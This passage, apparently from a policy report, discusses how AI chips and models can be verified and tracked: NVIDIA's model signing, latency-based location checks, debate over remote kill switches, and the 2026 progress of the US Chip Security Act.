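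NVIDIA publishes security bulletins and the reference values that customers need for attestation. Since March 2025, it has also signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature covers a list of digests for a model's files, including its weights and settings, so customers can check whether the files have been altered since NVIDIA signed them. It provides no evidence about the chip that later runs the model.

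Outsiders cannot confirm how many chips these companies inspect, how often a check fails or what happens to a machine that fails one. The SL5 draft lists security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI as contributors but states that being listed does not imply endorsement. Their involvement is not evidence that either company meets the standard. An auditor would need the inspection records and a chance to repeat some checks on machines the auditor chose.

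### Mandatory location checks and remote controls

Governments could also require chip makers to build checks into every accelerator. The main proposal in the United States is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop people smuggling AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists site inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible methods. For the last of these, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

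maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that responds over fibre in one millisecond must be within about 100 kilometres. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. This location check fails if someone copies the chip's secret key, since another machine could then respond in its place.

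CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish a data centre in Malaysia from one in mainland China, but not from another building across town.

Location records from the maker or the government would give overseers the independent inventory of chips that monitoring records lack, and could expose a cluster that the operator had never logged. However, the bill covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would provide no inventory of an American laboratory's domestic machines. Location records also would not show what any chip was computing.

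A control built into chips for one government may make them less secure for everyone. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* raises this objection, arguing that built-in remote controls create a single point of failure. It cites the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. The best known, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. Such flaws matter to overseers as well as owners, because the people a control is meant to restrain have the strongest reason to look for a way around it.

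NVIDIA's argument is strongest against kill switches. Anyone who stole the credentials for one could disable a large share of the world's AI chips at once. A location check that only responds to signed requests is less dangerous, because a thief could use it to locate chips but not to disable them. It still adds code that outsiders can reach, and a flaw in that code could affect every chip of the same design. On-site inspections would add no such code, but they would cost more and could miss chips moved before the inspectors arrived.

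There is also disagreement about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment.

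NVIDIA has since adopted a form of tracking itself. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. NVIDIA gave no start date. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The announcement weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible. It is also in tension with NVIDIA's earlier defence of optional software under the user's control, although a program on the server is easier to remove than a feature in the chip, which makes it safer for the owner but less reliable for an overseer.

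### The status of the Chip Security Act

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described this move as a new escalation in the rivalry with China.

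Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December that the measure could be added to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the bill within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the text.

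The committee's version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips and lets it choose the type. It also requires a rule within a year on reporting evidence of tampering with the mechanisms, and allows two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this version calls for "periodic" inspections instead of random ones, which could give owners time to hide chips. If the deadlines survive and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first requirements would be due by December 2027, and any stronger ones might not apply until December 2030.
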